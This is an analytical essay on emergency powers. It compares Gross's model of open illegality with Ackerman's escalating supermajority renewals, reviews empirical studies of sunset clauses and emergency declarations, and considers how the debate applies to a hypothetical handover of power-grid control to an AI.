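In the approval model, an expiry date lowers the expected damage from a mistake, whereas open illegality leaves the damage the same but makes the person responsible face heavier consequences.

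### Locke, Jefferson and a naval captain

The idea has roots in the *Second Treatise of Government* by the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke. Locke thought rulers need a "prerogative", a power to act for the public good where the law is silent, and sometimes against the law, because legislators can't foresee every danger. In his view, the people consent to such acts in advance without being asked, and if a ruler abuses the power, their only remedy is revolution.

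Gross accepted the power but thought Locke trusted rulers too much. He replaced general, silent consent with an explicit decision about each act afterward. This is closer to Thomas Jefferson's approach. In 1807, after a British warship attacked an American one while Congress was in recess, Jefferson bought munitions without Congress's approval. He later asked Congress to approve the spending and received broad support across the parties.

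Jefferson was less candid about the Louisiana Purchase of 1803. He believed that it went beyond the Constitution, but said so in a private letter, which, as Gross conceded, falls short of public confession.

The clearest case of ratification in the article concerns George Little, an American naval captain. During hostilities with France, Congress let the president order the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports. President Adams ordered it to seize ships sailing from them as well. Little's ship helped capture the Flying Fish, a Danish-flagged merchant ship, on its way from a French port. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that the president's order couldn't make the seizure legal, and that Little had to pay damages. Chief Justice Marshall admitted that he had at first leaned towards excusing Little. In 1807 Congress repaid Little's costs from the Treasury.

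The court decided whether Little had broken the law, while Congress decided only whether he should bear the cost. Gross thought it quite clear that Congress didn't mean to make the seizure legal.

Still, Little is a poor example of confession. The captain was following an order and had not set out to break the law, and the person who gave the order paid nothing.

Forgiveness could also take a long time. In 1815, General Andrew Jackson imprisoned a judge in New Orleans and ignored a court order to release a prisoner. He paid a $1,000 fine himself, and President Madison refused to ratify his actions. Congress took 29 years to repay him.

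### Does open illegality protect the law?

David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, objects that the model gives up on legality too early. In his view, parliaments, courts and ministers share a duty to find lawful ways to control emergency power. Telling officials they may act outside the law abandons that effort when people most need it. It also concedes a good deal to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who supported the Nazis and held that legal rules can't govern a true emergency.

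Gross called Schmitt's theory normatively unsound. He also answered the general objection that a government that breaks the law teaches everyone else to do the same. He argued that officials who admit to breaking a rule acknowledge that it still applies, but that when a government keeps rewriting the law to suit itself, people may conclude that it can make anything legal. Whether this reply works depends on the country. Gross accepted that his model needs a public that values its constitution, and that no model of emergency powers helps much without such a public.

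Gross also replies that keeping emergency acts out of the law altogether would prevent them from setting legal precedents. Justice Robert Jackson described this danger in 1944, when he dissented from the Supreme Court ruling that upheld the wartime order excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast. He argued that a military order would probably end with the emergency, but a ruling that approved it would remain available to later governments "like a loaded weapon".

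Posner and Vermeule, in *Inside or Outside the System?*, replied that officials can't keep their acts from becoming precedents just by labelling them illegal, because a later president can cite anything an earlier one did. Gross had conceded that illegal acts can set political precedents, but he thought that keeping them out of the law gave some extra protection.

American history gives Gross's critics some support, and some of the evidence is in his own footnotes. In 1861 Abraham Lincoln told Congress that some emergency measures had been necessary "whether strictly legal or not", and trusted Congress to ratify them, which it did. But Lincoln also argued at times that necessity made such measures lawful. Later presidents adopted that argument and, according to Gross, have claimed legal emergency powers instead of admitting illegality. Because Lincoln wavered between the two positions, this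 isn't a clear test, but it suggests that a successful illegal act can produce a legal doctrine.

### The charge of hidden utilitarianism

Critics also charge that the model is utilitarianism in disguise, because officials following it would act solely on what brings the greatest good to the greatest number. If so, the absolute ban on torture doesn't stop anyone from torturing when they think it would do more good overall.

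Gross answered with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's distinction between the "obvious question" of what to do and the "tragic question" of whether every available option involves serious moral wrong. Torturing the suspect may save the most lives and still be a wrong for which the investigators owe something. The philosopher Michael Walzer made a similar point about politicians with "dirty hands", who do what is necessary and know that it was wrong. The public can agree that an official made the best practical choice and still punish the official.

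This shows that the model isn't purely utilitarian. But the moral rule operates mainly after the act, when the suspect has already suffered. It protects the suspect beforehand only to the extent that investigators fear punishment, so the question is again whether the public ever punishes anyone.

Even some defenders of absolute rights allow exceptions in catastrophes. Gross cites the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who thought it fanatical to refuse to kill one innocent person if that would save a whole nation. The harder problem is that, in Gross's model, the official decides whether the catastrophe is real.

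### Legislatures that forgive almost anything

If legislators nearly always ratify, the uncertainty disappears and so does most of the deterrent. In a close parallel, people have been able since 1971 to sue American federal officials personally for certain constitutional violations. The government usually pays on the official's behalf, and Gross acknowledged that this had become practically automatic. He answered that deterring officials through personal liability is still a sound idea, even if the system works badly. But deterrence depends on what officials expect to happen, so personal liability will deter very few of them if nobody enforces it.

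The equation also shows that legislators must treat necessary and unnecessary acts differently, because uncertainty alone isn't enough. In this example, S is again 100 and k is 5, and the chances of ratification are invented.

| Legislature | Chance of ratifying a necessary act | Chance of ratifying an unnecessary act | Expected cost of a necessary act | Expected cost of an unnecessary act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
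| Discerning | 90% | 20% | 15 | 85 |
| Lenient | 95% | 95% | 10 | 10 |
| Unforgiving | 20% | 20% | 85 | 85 |

A discerning legislature discourages abuse and leaves officials fairly free to act in a real emergency. A lenient one discourages almost nothing. An unforgiving one responds as unpredictably to necessary acts as to unnecessary ones, so it deters both.

Gross had reasons to hope that legislators would judge the act carefully. They would vote after the crisis, with more information and less fear, and the official would have had to explain the act in public. Those are advantages over a renewal vote on day 85 of a bad winter. But a minister whose party holds 55 of 100 seats can probably count on an indemnity whether or not the act was necessary. The model seems to work only where the legislature is independent of the government, which is not the case in many parliamentary countries.

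### Ackerman's alternative: renewals that get harder

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Bruce Ackerman (2004), a law professor at Yale, shared the fear that emergency powers become normal but thought open illegality was a dangerous way to prevent this. He argued that once officials treat lawlessness as a virtue, they may stir up more panic and make arbitrary rule permanent. He also denied that terrorism on the scale of September 11 threatens the survival of an established democracy. In his view, a government needs extra powers for a short time after such an attack, to prevent another and reassure the public.

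He proposes making emergencies lawful but temporary. The executive could act alone for a week, or for two weeks if the legislature isn't sitting. After that, the emergency would lapse unless legislators approved it, and each further extension would need a larger majority.

| Stage | How long it lasts | Yes votes needed | No votes that end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | 2 or 3 months | 51 | 50 |
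| First renewal | 2 months | 60 | 41 |
| Second renewal | 2 months | 70 | 31 |
| Each later renewal | 2 months | 80 | 21 |

The grant stays reversible because it ends at each stage unless it is renewed. Each renewal needs a larger majority, so the government has to persuade more of its opponents. The hypothetical grid law, which passed by 55 votes to 45, would fail at its first renewal unless five more members supported it. Ackerman called this rising requirement a "supermajoritarian escalator".

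The escalator also restrains a government with a reliable majority. A government with 55 seats would need 5 opposition votes after the first term, 15 after the second and 25 after the third. Ackerman expected this to moderate the government's behaviour from the start, since a minister who abuses the power in January will need the opposition's help in March.

Ackerman preferred the escalator to a fixed limit. The Polish constitution allows an emergency of 90 days and one extension of 60 days, after which it must end even if the danger continues. He called that "an invitation to lawlessness", because a government still facing a threat would be tempted to ignore the limit. South Africa has a simple version of the escalator, in which extensions beyond the first few months need the votes of 60 percent of the National Assembly. But the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999,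 so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any other party.

### Early votes and repeated emergencies

The escalator may make the first vote easier, as critics of expiry dates fear. Ackerman welcomed this because civil libertarians could vote for the emergency at first to prove they were tough on terrorism, then use that record as political cover when they voted to end it. He saw no real harm in a first vote of 99 to 1 instead of 75 to 25, because the measure would pass anyway.

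That is reasonable after an attack like September 11. It is much less reassuring for a law that would otherwise fail by 42 votes to 58. There, the doubters' early votes create the grant as well as giving them cover. The escalator should then produce more grants, but shorter ones. Whether that is an improvement depends largely on how much damage occurs in the first two months.

A government could also try to declare a new emergency after the last one ended. In a footnote, Ackerman proposed that the threshold for a new emergency should fall at the same pace at which it rose. If an emergency ended because the government could not get 60 votes, 51 would be enough again two months later. A government that always had 55 votes could therefore hold the power for two months in every four, provided it could keep persuading its members that there was an emergency. That is half the time it would have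 under a plain renewable grant, which would never lapse.

The escalator gives the executive more reason to hide mistakes, because it now needs opposition votes and bad news loses them. Ackerman saw this problem and proposed that opposition parties hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. The executive would have to give those committees all its documents immediately, and they would decide how much to publish. After the emergency, an opposition-led inquiry would report within a year.

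### Who would adopt the escalator?

In *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2006), Vermeule responded to the book in which Ackerman developed the idea, arguing that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his remedy. On this view, a proposal defeats itself if the people who would have to carry it out lack the motives, beliefs or opportunities it requires.

In the original article, Ackerman expected politicians to respond to each attack with repressive laws and to win applause for disregarding civil liberties. But the same politicians would have to adopt a rule that stops them from doing this, and then obey it during a panic. Politicians restrained enough to do that would have less need of the rule.

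Posner and Vermeule later compared this kind of mistake to a puzzle in economics known as the determinacy paradox. If an economist explains a bad policy by saying that officials are selfish, the economist can't then expect those officials to adopt a better policy because it serves the public. Gross's argument has a similar problem. It allows officials to be selfish, because fear of punishment restrains them, but it requires the legislators who judge them to put fairness ahead of party.

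Ackerman's partial answer is that people sometimes bind themselves in calm times against what they may do in a panic. South Africans did so when they wrote a new constitution after apartheid, having had bitter experience of emergency rule. Posner and Vermeule themselves accept that a theorist can nearly always find some consistent set of assumptions, though it may be implausible. Vermeule's objection therefore doesn't prove that the escalator is impossible, but it does mean that the escalator's supporters must say when politicians would have a reason to adopt it.

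In the United States that moment may not last. Ackerman admitted that a constitutional amendment had no chance and suggested a statute instead. But Congress can amend a statute by simple majority, so a frightened Congress could remove the 80 percent requirement with far fewer votes than it would need to meet it.

### Applying the dispute to AI

Neither Gross nor Ackerman was writing about AI, so applying their dispute to it goes beyond what either argued. Suppose hackers attack the grid in the invented country and there is no grid law. The operator already uses an AI that recommends which districts to cut off, and a controller has to approve each plan. The minister tells the operator to let the AI act directly, which is illegal, and the AI does so for 20 days.

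An official who admits to breaking the law can lose their job or have to pay damages, but an AI can't, so the law has to deter the people around it. The minister gave the instruction, the head of the grid operator passed it on, a controller changed the setting, and a software company supplied the system. Captain Little's case suggests that courts may hold the person who carried out the instruction responsible and not the person who gave it. A law could name in advance one person who is responsible for any unauthorised use, without authorising the use itself.

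It is also unclear what that person would confess to. If the AI makes a new plan every five minutes, it makes 5,760 plans in 20 days, and the minister can truthfully say that their only decision was to switch it on. Gross wanted the public to judge particular acts by people who had faced a moral choice. If the AI cuts off a dialysis clinic on the second night, perhaps nobody considered that choice. Parliament could ratify or condemn the handover as a whole, but that is a much vaguer judgment than the one on Captain Little.

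#### Acting at short notice

Police officers can break the law in an emergency without new equipment, but an AI that controls a power grid needs access to switches, live data and staff who know how to stop it. Someone has to buy, connect and test the AI before the crisis. If the law forbids that preparation, officials who want to use the AI illegally have to start breaking the law in ordinary times, when they can't plead an emergency. If they obey the law, the AI won't be ready when the crisis comes.

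Open illegality should therefore lead to less use of specialised systems than a grant would, but operators have two ways around the obstacle. One is to start with an AI that is lawfully in place as an adviser, as in this example. The operator has already done the expensive work, and the only illegal step is removing a human approval. The other is to give a general-purpose AI agent a controller's login and written instructions. A desperate operator could do this within hours, but nobody would have tested the agent on that grid. A ban on preparation could reduce the number of illegal handovers but make those that still happen more dangerous.

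A legislature could allow testing and still forbid use. Testing would make illegal use safer but also easier, which would weaken the barrier that Gross relied on. He worried about officials becoming accustomed to a convenient power, and they would be strongly tempted to use a fully tested system sitting idle during a crisis.

#### Candour or secrecy

An official will confess only if hiding seems riskier. In the earlier example, confessing carried an expected penalty of 35. If the penalty for being caught after a cover-up is 140, an official who cares only about the penalty confesses when the chance of discovery is above one in four (35/140). A lenient legislature encourages candour by lowering the expected penalty for confessing, but this also weakens the deterrent against breaking the law. Gross's proposal needs penalties heavy enough to make officials hesitate but not so heavy that they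 hide what they did.

AI could make illegal emergency measures easier to hide. Everyone can see that a district has no electricity, but not whether a person or a machine chose to cut it off. The controller might approve every plan without reading them. On paper a human would still be in charge, and the minister would have nothing obvious to confess. But software usually leaves records, and several people at the operator and the supplier would know what had happened. Much would depend on whether the law required the operator to keep those records and show them to someone outside the government.

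Ackerman's approach has an advantage because a lawful grant can make the power conditional on keeping records of how often controllers reject a plan and how long they spend reading each one. His opposition-led committees could then inspect those records. A lawful grant also lets the operator test the system and lets parliament name the responsible person beforehand. But under a lawful grant, officials no longer risk punishment just for using the power.

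#### When the votes run out

The escalator would fit an AI grant less well if people lost the ability to do the work. When special police powers lapse, the police go back to their old rules. When the grid AI's authority lapses, people have to take over, and after six months they may be out of practice. That is also when the number of votes needed to end the grant falls from 31 to 21. The minority would gain the legal power to end the grant just when ending it was hardest in practice, and the government could tell them that a vote against renewal was a vote for blackouts.

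The gap between law and reality that Ackerman criticised in Poland would then reappear under his own rule. Parliament could reduce it by making each renewal depend on a drill in which controllers run the grid without the AI. A failed drill would have to be grounds for retraining them, not for renewal, because the operator would otherwise gain from letting their skills decline.

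## Statistical studies of laws and emergency declarations

Critics of expiry dates and supporters of open illegality both assume that politicians use emergency power more when it has fewer downsides for them. Economists have tested versions of this assumption with data on bills in the US Congress and on emergencies around the world. None of these studies covers AI or compares emergency grants with and without expiry dates.

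### Bills with an expiry date

Gersen had only anecdotes to support the idea that opponents find a temporary law harder to stop than a permanent one. In *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, Fagan and Bilgel (2015) used bills from the 110th US Congress (January 2007 to January 2009) to test statistically whether adding a sunset clause makes a bill more likely to become law.

Comparing pass rates for bills with and without expiry dates can't show whether the dates help bills pass, because legislators don't add them at random. Suppose 12 percent of bills without expiry dates pass. If legislators add expiry dates to bills in trouble, those bills might have a 2 percent chance of passing without the date and a 12 percent chance with it. Both groups would then pass at the same rate, and the comparison would miss a gain of ten percentage points. If legislators instead add expiry dates to bills that are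 already close to a deal, those bills might have a 50 percent chance with or without the date. The comparison would then show a gain of 38 points even though the date had no effect.

Economists try to get round this with an instrument, which is something that affects the choice (here, whether to include an expiry date) but has no other connection with the outcome. Fagan and Bilgel used the number of children the legislator had. In simplified form, their method fits two equations together:

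the bill has an expiry date if a + cK + u > 0

the bill becomes law if d + eS + v > 0

K is the number of children, and S is 1 if the bill has an expiry date and 0 if it doesn't. The terms u and v stand for all other relevant factors, such as how controversial the bill is. The method allows u and v to be correlated, to account for legislators who add expiry dates because a bill looks weak. The effect of the expiry date is e.

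Fagan and Bilgel estimated that an expiry date raises a bill's chance of passing by sixty percent on average, and by about twenty percent for bills that had one. Underhill and Ayres cite the study as evidence that statutes with expiry dates are more likely to pass.

### Is the number of children a believable instrument?

The instrument works only if family size changes how often legislators use expiry dates. Researchers can check this in the data, but it isn't obvious why family size would have this effect. Parents may think more about the long term, but that could make them prefer either laws that last or laws that the next generation can reconsider.

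Family size must also affect a bill's passage only through expiry dates, which is much harder to believe. Legislators with large families may be older and so more senior, which helps their bills. Family size also tends to vary with religion, region and party, and party mattered a great deal in a Congress where Democrats controlled both chambers. Researchers can adjust for age and party, but not for everything that influences how many children people have. Children can also influence votes directly, since members of Congress with a larger share of daughters vote more liberally on women's issues. That finding concerns the children's sex, not their number, but it shows that family life can affect lawmaking in ways unrelated to expiry dates.

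Even a small effect of this kind would badly distort the result. Suppose legislators with large families put expiry dates in 12 percent of their bills and other legislators in 8 percent, and that 5 percent of the first group's bills pass, against 4.2 percent of the second group's. If family size affects passage only through expiry dates, four extra expiry dates per hundred bills produce 0.8 extra laws, so an expiry date raises a bill's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. But if seniority explains half of the extra laws, the true effect is 10 points, and a difference of 0.4 laws per hundred bills, too small for anyone to notice, has doubled the estimate.

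The method can also produce an estimate when the instrument is nearly useless, because it assumes that u and v follow a particular bell-shaped distribution. Some of the estimated effect may come from that assumption.

The sixty percent figure is the less credible of the two. This method normally gives results in percentage points, and only a few percent of the bills introduced in Congress become law. An average gain of sixty points across all bills would mean that most failed bills could have passed if their sponsors had just added an end date. That average would have to include bills for which an expiry date makes little sense, such as one to name a post office. If the figure is instead a relative increase, it would raise a 3 percent chance of passage to about 5 percent, which is easier to believe and much less important.

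The gap between the two figures may still be informative, because in this kind of model the same push moves a bill with middling chances much further than a long shot or a near certainty. For example, a push that raises one bill's chance of passing from 16 to 84 percent would raise another's from 0.3 to only 21 percent. The smaller effect on bills with expiry dates would therefore be expected if legislators mostly added the dates to long shots, or to bills that were almost sure to pass anyway.

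Even if accurate, the twenty percent estimate supports both sides. Suppose that 100 bills have expiry dates and 50 of them pass. If the clause adds 20 percentage points to the passage rate, 20 of the 50 passed because of it, as the critics argue. The other 30 would have passed anyway, probably without an end date, so the clause shortened them.

The study's instrument is weak, so its result should carry little weight by itself. The direction of the estimated effect fits the bargaining over the Patriot Act, and it's reasonable to think that expiry dates help some bills pass. But the data cover two years of ordinary lawmaking, in which most bills fail for lack of attention. Emergency bills get that attention and often pass by huge margins, so an expiry date is less likely to make a difference. The study also provides no evidence about openly illegal action, because it covers only attempts to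 make law.

### Measuring the cost of an emergency

Most of the statistical evidence on states of emergency comes from the economists Christian Bjørnskov of Aarhus University and Stefan Voigt of the University of Hamburg, who treat a declaration as a decision with advantages and drawbacks for the government. In *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (2018), they studied what leads governments to declare one. At least 137 countries had a state of emergency at some point between 1985 and 2014.

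They score both sides of the decision from the text of each country's constitution, as they explain in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of their 2024 book. The benefit is the extra power a government gains, such as the right to suspend civil liberties, dissolve parliament, censor the media or seize property. The cost depends on three rules:

| Rule | Cheapest for the government (scores 1) | Most expensive (scores 0) |
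|---|---|---|
| Who declares the emergency | The head of government or the cabinet | The legislature, or another body such as a court |
| Who must approve it | Nobody | The legislature, or another body such as a court |
| Which reasons count | "Internal security" or "general danger" | Only war and natural disasters |

The country's score is the average of the three. Bjørnskov and Voigt call it the cost index, but a high score means a low cost, so "ease score" is a clearer name.

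The score does not account for time limits. A constitution that lets the government declare an emergency for any general danger, requires a vote of parliament, and ends the emergency after 60 days scores 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67. Without the 60-day limit, it would still score 0.67. The score also does not depend on how large a majority parliament needs, so Ackerman's escalator would not change it. Bjørnskov and Voigt accept that ideally it would reflect the size of the majority, and they name a sunset clause as one way to restrain a government.

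Enough information exists to test directly whether countries with constitutional time limits on emergencies declare more of them. By one count, just under 19 percent of constitutions in 1979 set a time limit that only the legislature could extend, and 35.9 percent did in 2017. The result would still be hard to interpret, since people who have suffered under endless emergencies are probably the most likely to write a time limit into their constitution.

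The long-term trends give critics of expiry dates a little support. In *Contracting for Catastrophe*, Voigt (2021) reports that the average score for emergency powers, which combines ease and benefits, rose from 0.23 in 1950 to almost 0.35 in 2011. So time limits spread while constitutions were also giving governments more emergency power. But former colonies account for part of the rise, because many became independent with strict rules and soon loosened them. Ghana's score rose from 0.14 in its 1957 constitution to 0.51 in 1969.

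### Natural disasters and political turmoil

Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments declare more emergencies after natural disasters when declaring one is easier. They found no such effect after political turmoil.

They also found that an economic crisis makes governments more likely to declare an emergency over turmoil. One plausible explanation for the whole pattern is that turmoil threatens the government itself, which then values extra power so highly that one more vote in parliament won't stop it. After a flood, the government usually has less to gain, so a small obstacle can change its decision.

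This is the best evidence that how hard approval is to get affects how often governments use emergency power. If the finding also applies to expiry dates, they should increase grants more in crises that don't threaten the government's own survival. A 90-day limit could therefore well make a difference in the invented ice storm, but it would probably matter less after hackers attacked the grid. This is still an inference, because the ease score covers who must agree to an emergency, while an expiry date changes how much they give away by agreeing.

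The finding on turmoil is awkward for Gross, who wanted officials to hesitate especially in violent crises. But he relied on fear of prosecution or of losing office to restrain them, and the ease score doesn't measure that fear. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, found some evidence that governments respond to such fears. In 79 countries with Western-style constitutions, governments were less likely to declare an emergency over terrorism in an election year, supposedly because they expected it to be unpopular. This is mildly encouraging for Gross, but a government that avoids a declaration before an election may just wait until afterwards or take the same measures under another name.

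### The pandemic as a test

Nearly every government faced the same virus in early 2020, and 99 of them, almost exactly half, had declared an emergency by May 10. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) used this as something close to a natural experiment, following each country day by day until it declared an emergency.

The extra power a government stood to gain strongly predicted declarations. A gain of 0.1 on the benefit score (which runs from 0 to 1) multiplied the odds of a declaration on any given day by an estimated 2.3. The same gain on the ease score multiplied the odds by about 1.4, but the margin of error ran from 0.7 to 2.7, so the effect was not statistically significant. These results don't establish that ease mattered, though it may have mattered as much as power. In one version of the analysis, ease counted for significantly more in democracies than in autocracies.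 Among democracies alone, its effect was again too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

A pandemic is a natural disaster, so the earlier study's findings would suggest that procedural obstacles should have had an effect. The results may differ because a threat on that scale could push a government past almost any such obstacle.

Bjørnskov and Voigt concluded that governments behaved like power-maximisers. They also concluded that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant, but this goes too far, because in their own estimates governments were more likely to declare an emergency as recorded infections rose.

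The pandemic also showed that a count of declarations can miss a lot of emergency power. Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees without declaring an emergency, and India's government ordered a national lockdown by decree. Among democracies, those with wide decree powers were less likely to declare:

| Democracies | Narrow decree powers | Wide decree powers |
|---|---|---|
| Small gain from declaring | 79% declared | 41% declared |
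| Large gain from declaring | 79% declared | 60% declared |

Autocracies had no such clear pattern. When they had little to gain from declaring an emergency, those with wide decree powers declared one more often than the others (45 percent against 18 percent).

Counts of formal grants could therefore be a misleading measure of delegation to AI. If parliament makes a grant like the grid law hard to get, a minister might use a decree or an ordinary software contract to the same end. Formal grants would then fall while delegation stayed the same. An expiry date could instead raise the count by bringing into the open some delegation that would otherwise have happened by decree.

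Bjørnskov and Voigt ended the article by recommending that constitutions limit emergencies to a fixed period and that laws passed during an emergency lapse when it ends. This may be good advice, but their estimates don't support it, since the scores don't take time limits into account.

### Countries with no emergency rules

About a tenth of countries have no emergency provisions in their constitutions. Austria, for example, abolished its 1934 provisions and never replaced them. According to the 2018 study, countries without such provisions declare emergencies significantly more often than the rest.

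If countries without written emergency rules declare more emergencies, written rules seem to be the better restraint. That would seem to be evidence against Gross, whom Voigt classes with the writers who think that constitutions should not regulate emergencies. Voigt also objects that this approach does not explain how a country gets back to normal.

But governments in these countries usually declare emergencies under ordinary statutes, so they act lawfully. Officials have no illegal act to admit and don't risk punishment if the public disapproves. The comparison therefore doesn't test Gross's proposal.

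These countries are closer to the hypothetical parliament that hands over the grid with a one-page law. Where the constitution sets no special conditions, a simple majority can create emergency powers and use them again in later crises. The result may therefore be better evidence about grants that are easy to make than about open illegality. It would suggest that emergencies become more frequent when ordinary law is enough to authorise them, which is roughly what Gross feared about accommodation.

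The comparison rests on descriptive statistics, so other differences between the countries could explain it. When Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) reworked the article as a book chapter, in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, their summary repeated the result about cost but left this one out. They may only have wanted a shorter summary, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on the comparison.

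The rest of their research also leaves out ordinary statutes. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same book, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) explain that they study only constitutions because a government can change a statute quickly when an emergency arises, so a statute doesn't really bind it. That is a sensible reason, but it means the best data on emergencies leave out statutes, which the argument about expiry dates is mostly about. The Patriot Act, the Covid laws of 2020 and the invented grid law are all statutes.

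### Unlawful emergencies

In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115 of them, about 13 percent, as unlawful. They counted an emergency as unlawful if the government broke the constitution's rules when declaring it, exceeded its powers during it, or kept it going past the maximum term. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies.

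They also found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This may be because a government facing too many hurdles bypasses them, as Ackerman feared in Poland's case. If so, a country can reduce emergency power only so far by making it harder to obtain, because some governments will take it anyway.

But one result in a working-paper version of the study (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2021) doesn't fit this reading. In a smaller group of 97 emergencies that governments declared over domestic events, unlawful ones were more common where the constitution allowed emergencies for more reasons. A longer list of reasons makes declaring easier, so a strict rule and a loose one were both associated with more illegality. They left the second-chamber result out of their summary when they turned the article into a chapter, *Unconstitutional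 States of Emergency* (2024).

Part of the explanation may be that a government can only break a rule that exists. If two countries each have ten emergencies lasting eight months, but only one country has a six-month limit, that country has ten unlawful emergencies and the other has none, although the two governments behaved identically. Time limits and approval rules will therefore raise the number of recorded violations even if they do no harm, and even if they shorten some emergencies.

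*Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026), the latest study, reversed the earlier result on democracies. It found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, and also more likely in countries with a better rule of law or more permissive emergency provisions. Countries with strong courts may be better at finding violations. In many countries, top courts dealt with dozens of pandemic cases in which judges held that the executive had gone too far.

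The 115 unlawful emergencies are not trials of Gross's proposal, because the definition covers only whether a government broke the rules, not whether it admitted doing so or was forgiven afterwards. Governments that break emergency rules often deny it. In March 2020 the Serbian government banned gatherings of more than 100 people and declared an emergency four days later. Instead of admitting a breach, it made the legal argument that its own ban prevented parliament from meeting, so parliament did not give the confirmation the constitution required.

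A better test of open illegality would start from these 115 cases. Researchers would have to find out which officials confessed, what happened to them, and whether their successors were more careful. There might be too few confessions for statistical analysis, but even a handful would give a better idea of how often the public punishes officials who confess.

### Effects on rights and lives

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, reported that the easier it is to declare an emergency, the larger the negative effects on basic human rights. Their data cover natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011.

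The detailed estimates are much weaker than that summary suggests. *Emergencies* used two standard measures of human rights, one covering physical safety from the state and the other covering freedoms such as speech and movement. The ease score had no statistically significant link with either measure, whether the disaster was large or small. Easier declaration was associated with more civil conflict as disasters became more severe, but also with slightly better democracy scores after severe disasters, which points the other way. The claim about rights may be true, but these estimates don't establish it.

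The clearer result is that more people died after disasters in countries whose constitutions gave the government more emergency powers, controlling for the number of people affected. A 0.1 rise in the benefit score was associated with about 8 percent more deaths. The power to suspend rights seemed to account for most of this association. The ease score had no significant effect on deaths overall.

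Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. However, the results were the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. Powers that a government never activated can hardly have caused the deaths, so something else about these countries may explain them. Perhaps constitutions that give a leader sweeping powers are more common in badly run states.

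For the cost argument, these results suggest that the contents of a grant deserve at least as much attention as the number of grants. The harm may be small if an expiry date leads parliament to approve the same narrow grant more often, but the evidence gives more reason to worry if it leads parliament to let the AI ration gas and water as well. However, a president's power to censor newspapers is very different from software's power to cut off a district's electricity, and most of the powers in the benefit score have no counterpart in the grid law.

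Bjørnskov and Voigt also report, in the introduction to their book, that countries take longer to return to their earlier levels of freedom after an emergency where the government could gain substantially more power by declaring one. In the approval model, q (the chance that a bad grant really ends) may therefore be lower for broad grants than for narrow ones. Parliament would then need to be more confident before approving a broad grant, even if both had the same 90-day limit. But Bjørnskov and Voigt measured the recovery of freedoms, not whether powers lapsed on time, and a country can take years to recover from an emergency that ended on schedule.

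## Experiments on expiry dates and on algorithms people can overrule

Statistics on bills and declarations can't show how a legislator would have judged the same law without its expiry date. Experiments get closer because researchers can randomly assign people to read different versions of one law. The existing experiments each cover half of the question. Some test whether people support a law more when it will expire, and others test whether people delegate a decision to an algorithm more readily when they can overrule it.

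### One bill with three possible endings

In autumn 2019, Underhill and Ayres recruited 1,639 US adults through an online marketplace for small jobs. Each read about one imaginary bill in Congress, whose subject, politics and ending were assigned at random. The bill addressed either deaths from drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. The liberal overdose bill would let people use drugs legally in places with medical help, the conservative one would increase the penalties for possession, and the neutral one would require training for police officers and paramedics. The Medicaid bills varied in a similar way, with the conservative one requiring many people to work or volunteer.

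A third of the participants read a bill with no end date. Another third read a bill that would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. The rest read a bill with a conditional sunset, meaning it would expire after five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked. All three bills also funded a study of the law's effects, so the promise of an evaluation couldn't explain any extra support for the bills with expiry dates.

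Participants rated their support from 1 to 7. Neither kind of expiry date clearly raised it, although Underhill and Ayres had expected both to. Across all the bills, the ordinary expiry date changed average support by −0.003 points and the conditional one by +0.056. The margin of error was about 0.22 points either way, so an average gain of more than about 0.3 is unlikely.

| Who judged which bills | No expiry date | Expires after five years | Expires unless it worked |
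|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, neutral bills | 5.64 | 5.56 | 5.50 |
| Everyone, liberal bills | 4.75 | 4.49 | 4.68 |
| Everyone, conservative bills | 3.54 | 3.87 | 3.92 |
| Liberals, conservative bills | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Liberals, liberal bills | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Conservatives, liberal bills | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Conservatives, conservative bills | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

### Who changed their minds

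Liberals supported conservative bills more when the bills had an expiry date. An ordinary expiry date raised their support by 0.55 points and a conditional one by 0.63, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Expiry dates didn't raise conservatives' support for liberal bills. Underhill and Ayres called this a "sucker" effect, since one side compromises and the other doesn't.

The difference between the two sides is less certain than that label suggests. Only about 60 conservatives read each version of the liberal bills, and their average reaction to the ordinary expiry date (a drop of 0.18) has a margin of error of almost 0.8 points, wide enough to include a gain as large as the liberals'. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the two reactions differ by 0.73 points, give or take 0.96, so the difference could easily be chance. Underhill and Ayres warned that the study was too small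 for firm conclusions about subgroups and that they had not corrected for running many tests.

A sturdier result is that, across the full sample, expiry dates raised support for conservative bills more than for neutral ones. Conservatives contributed to this too, although their gain was at best borderline. A bill's content may therefore matter as much as the reader's politics. The conservative bills imposed penalties and work requirements, while the liberal and neutral ones mostly offered services, permission or training. People may value an end date more when a law restricts someone. If so, an expiry date might raise support for emergency powers, which usually restrict people, more than the average result suggests. But the experiment varied restriction and politics together, so it can't separate their effects.

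A gain in average support doesn't necessarily change any votes. Liberals' average support rose from 2.70 to 3.25, still below the midpoint of 4, so most of them probably remained opposed. Their support for liberal bills fell slightly when the bills would expire, from 5.24 to 4.92, but stayed well above the midpoint. In the invented parliament, the grid law passed because 13 doubters switched to supporting it and no supporter switched to opposing it. The published averages don't show how many participants switched sides.

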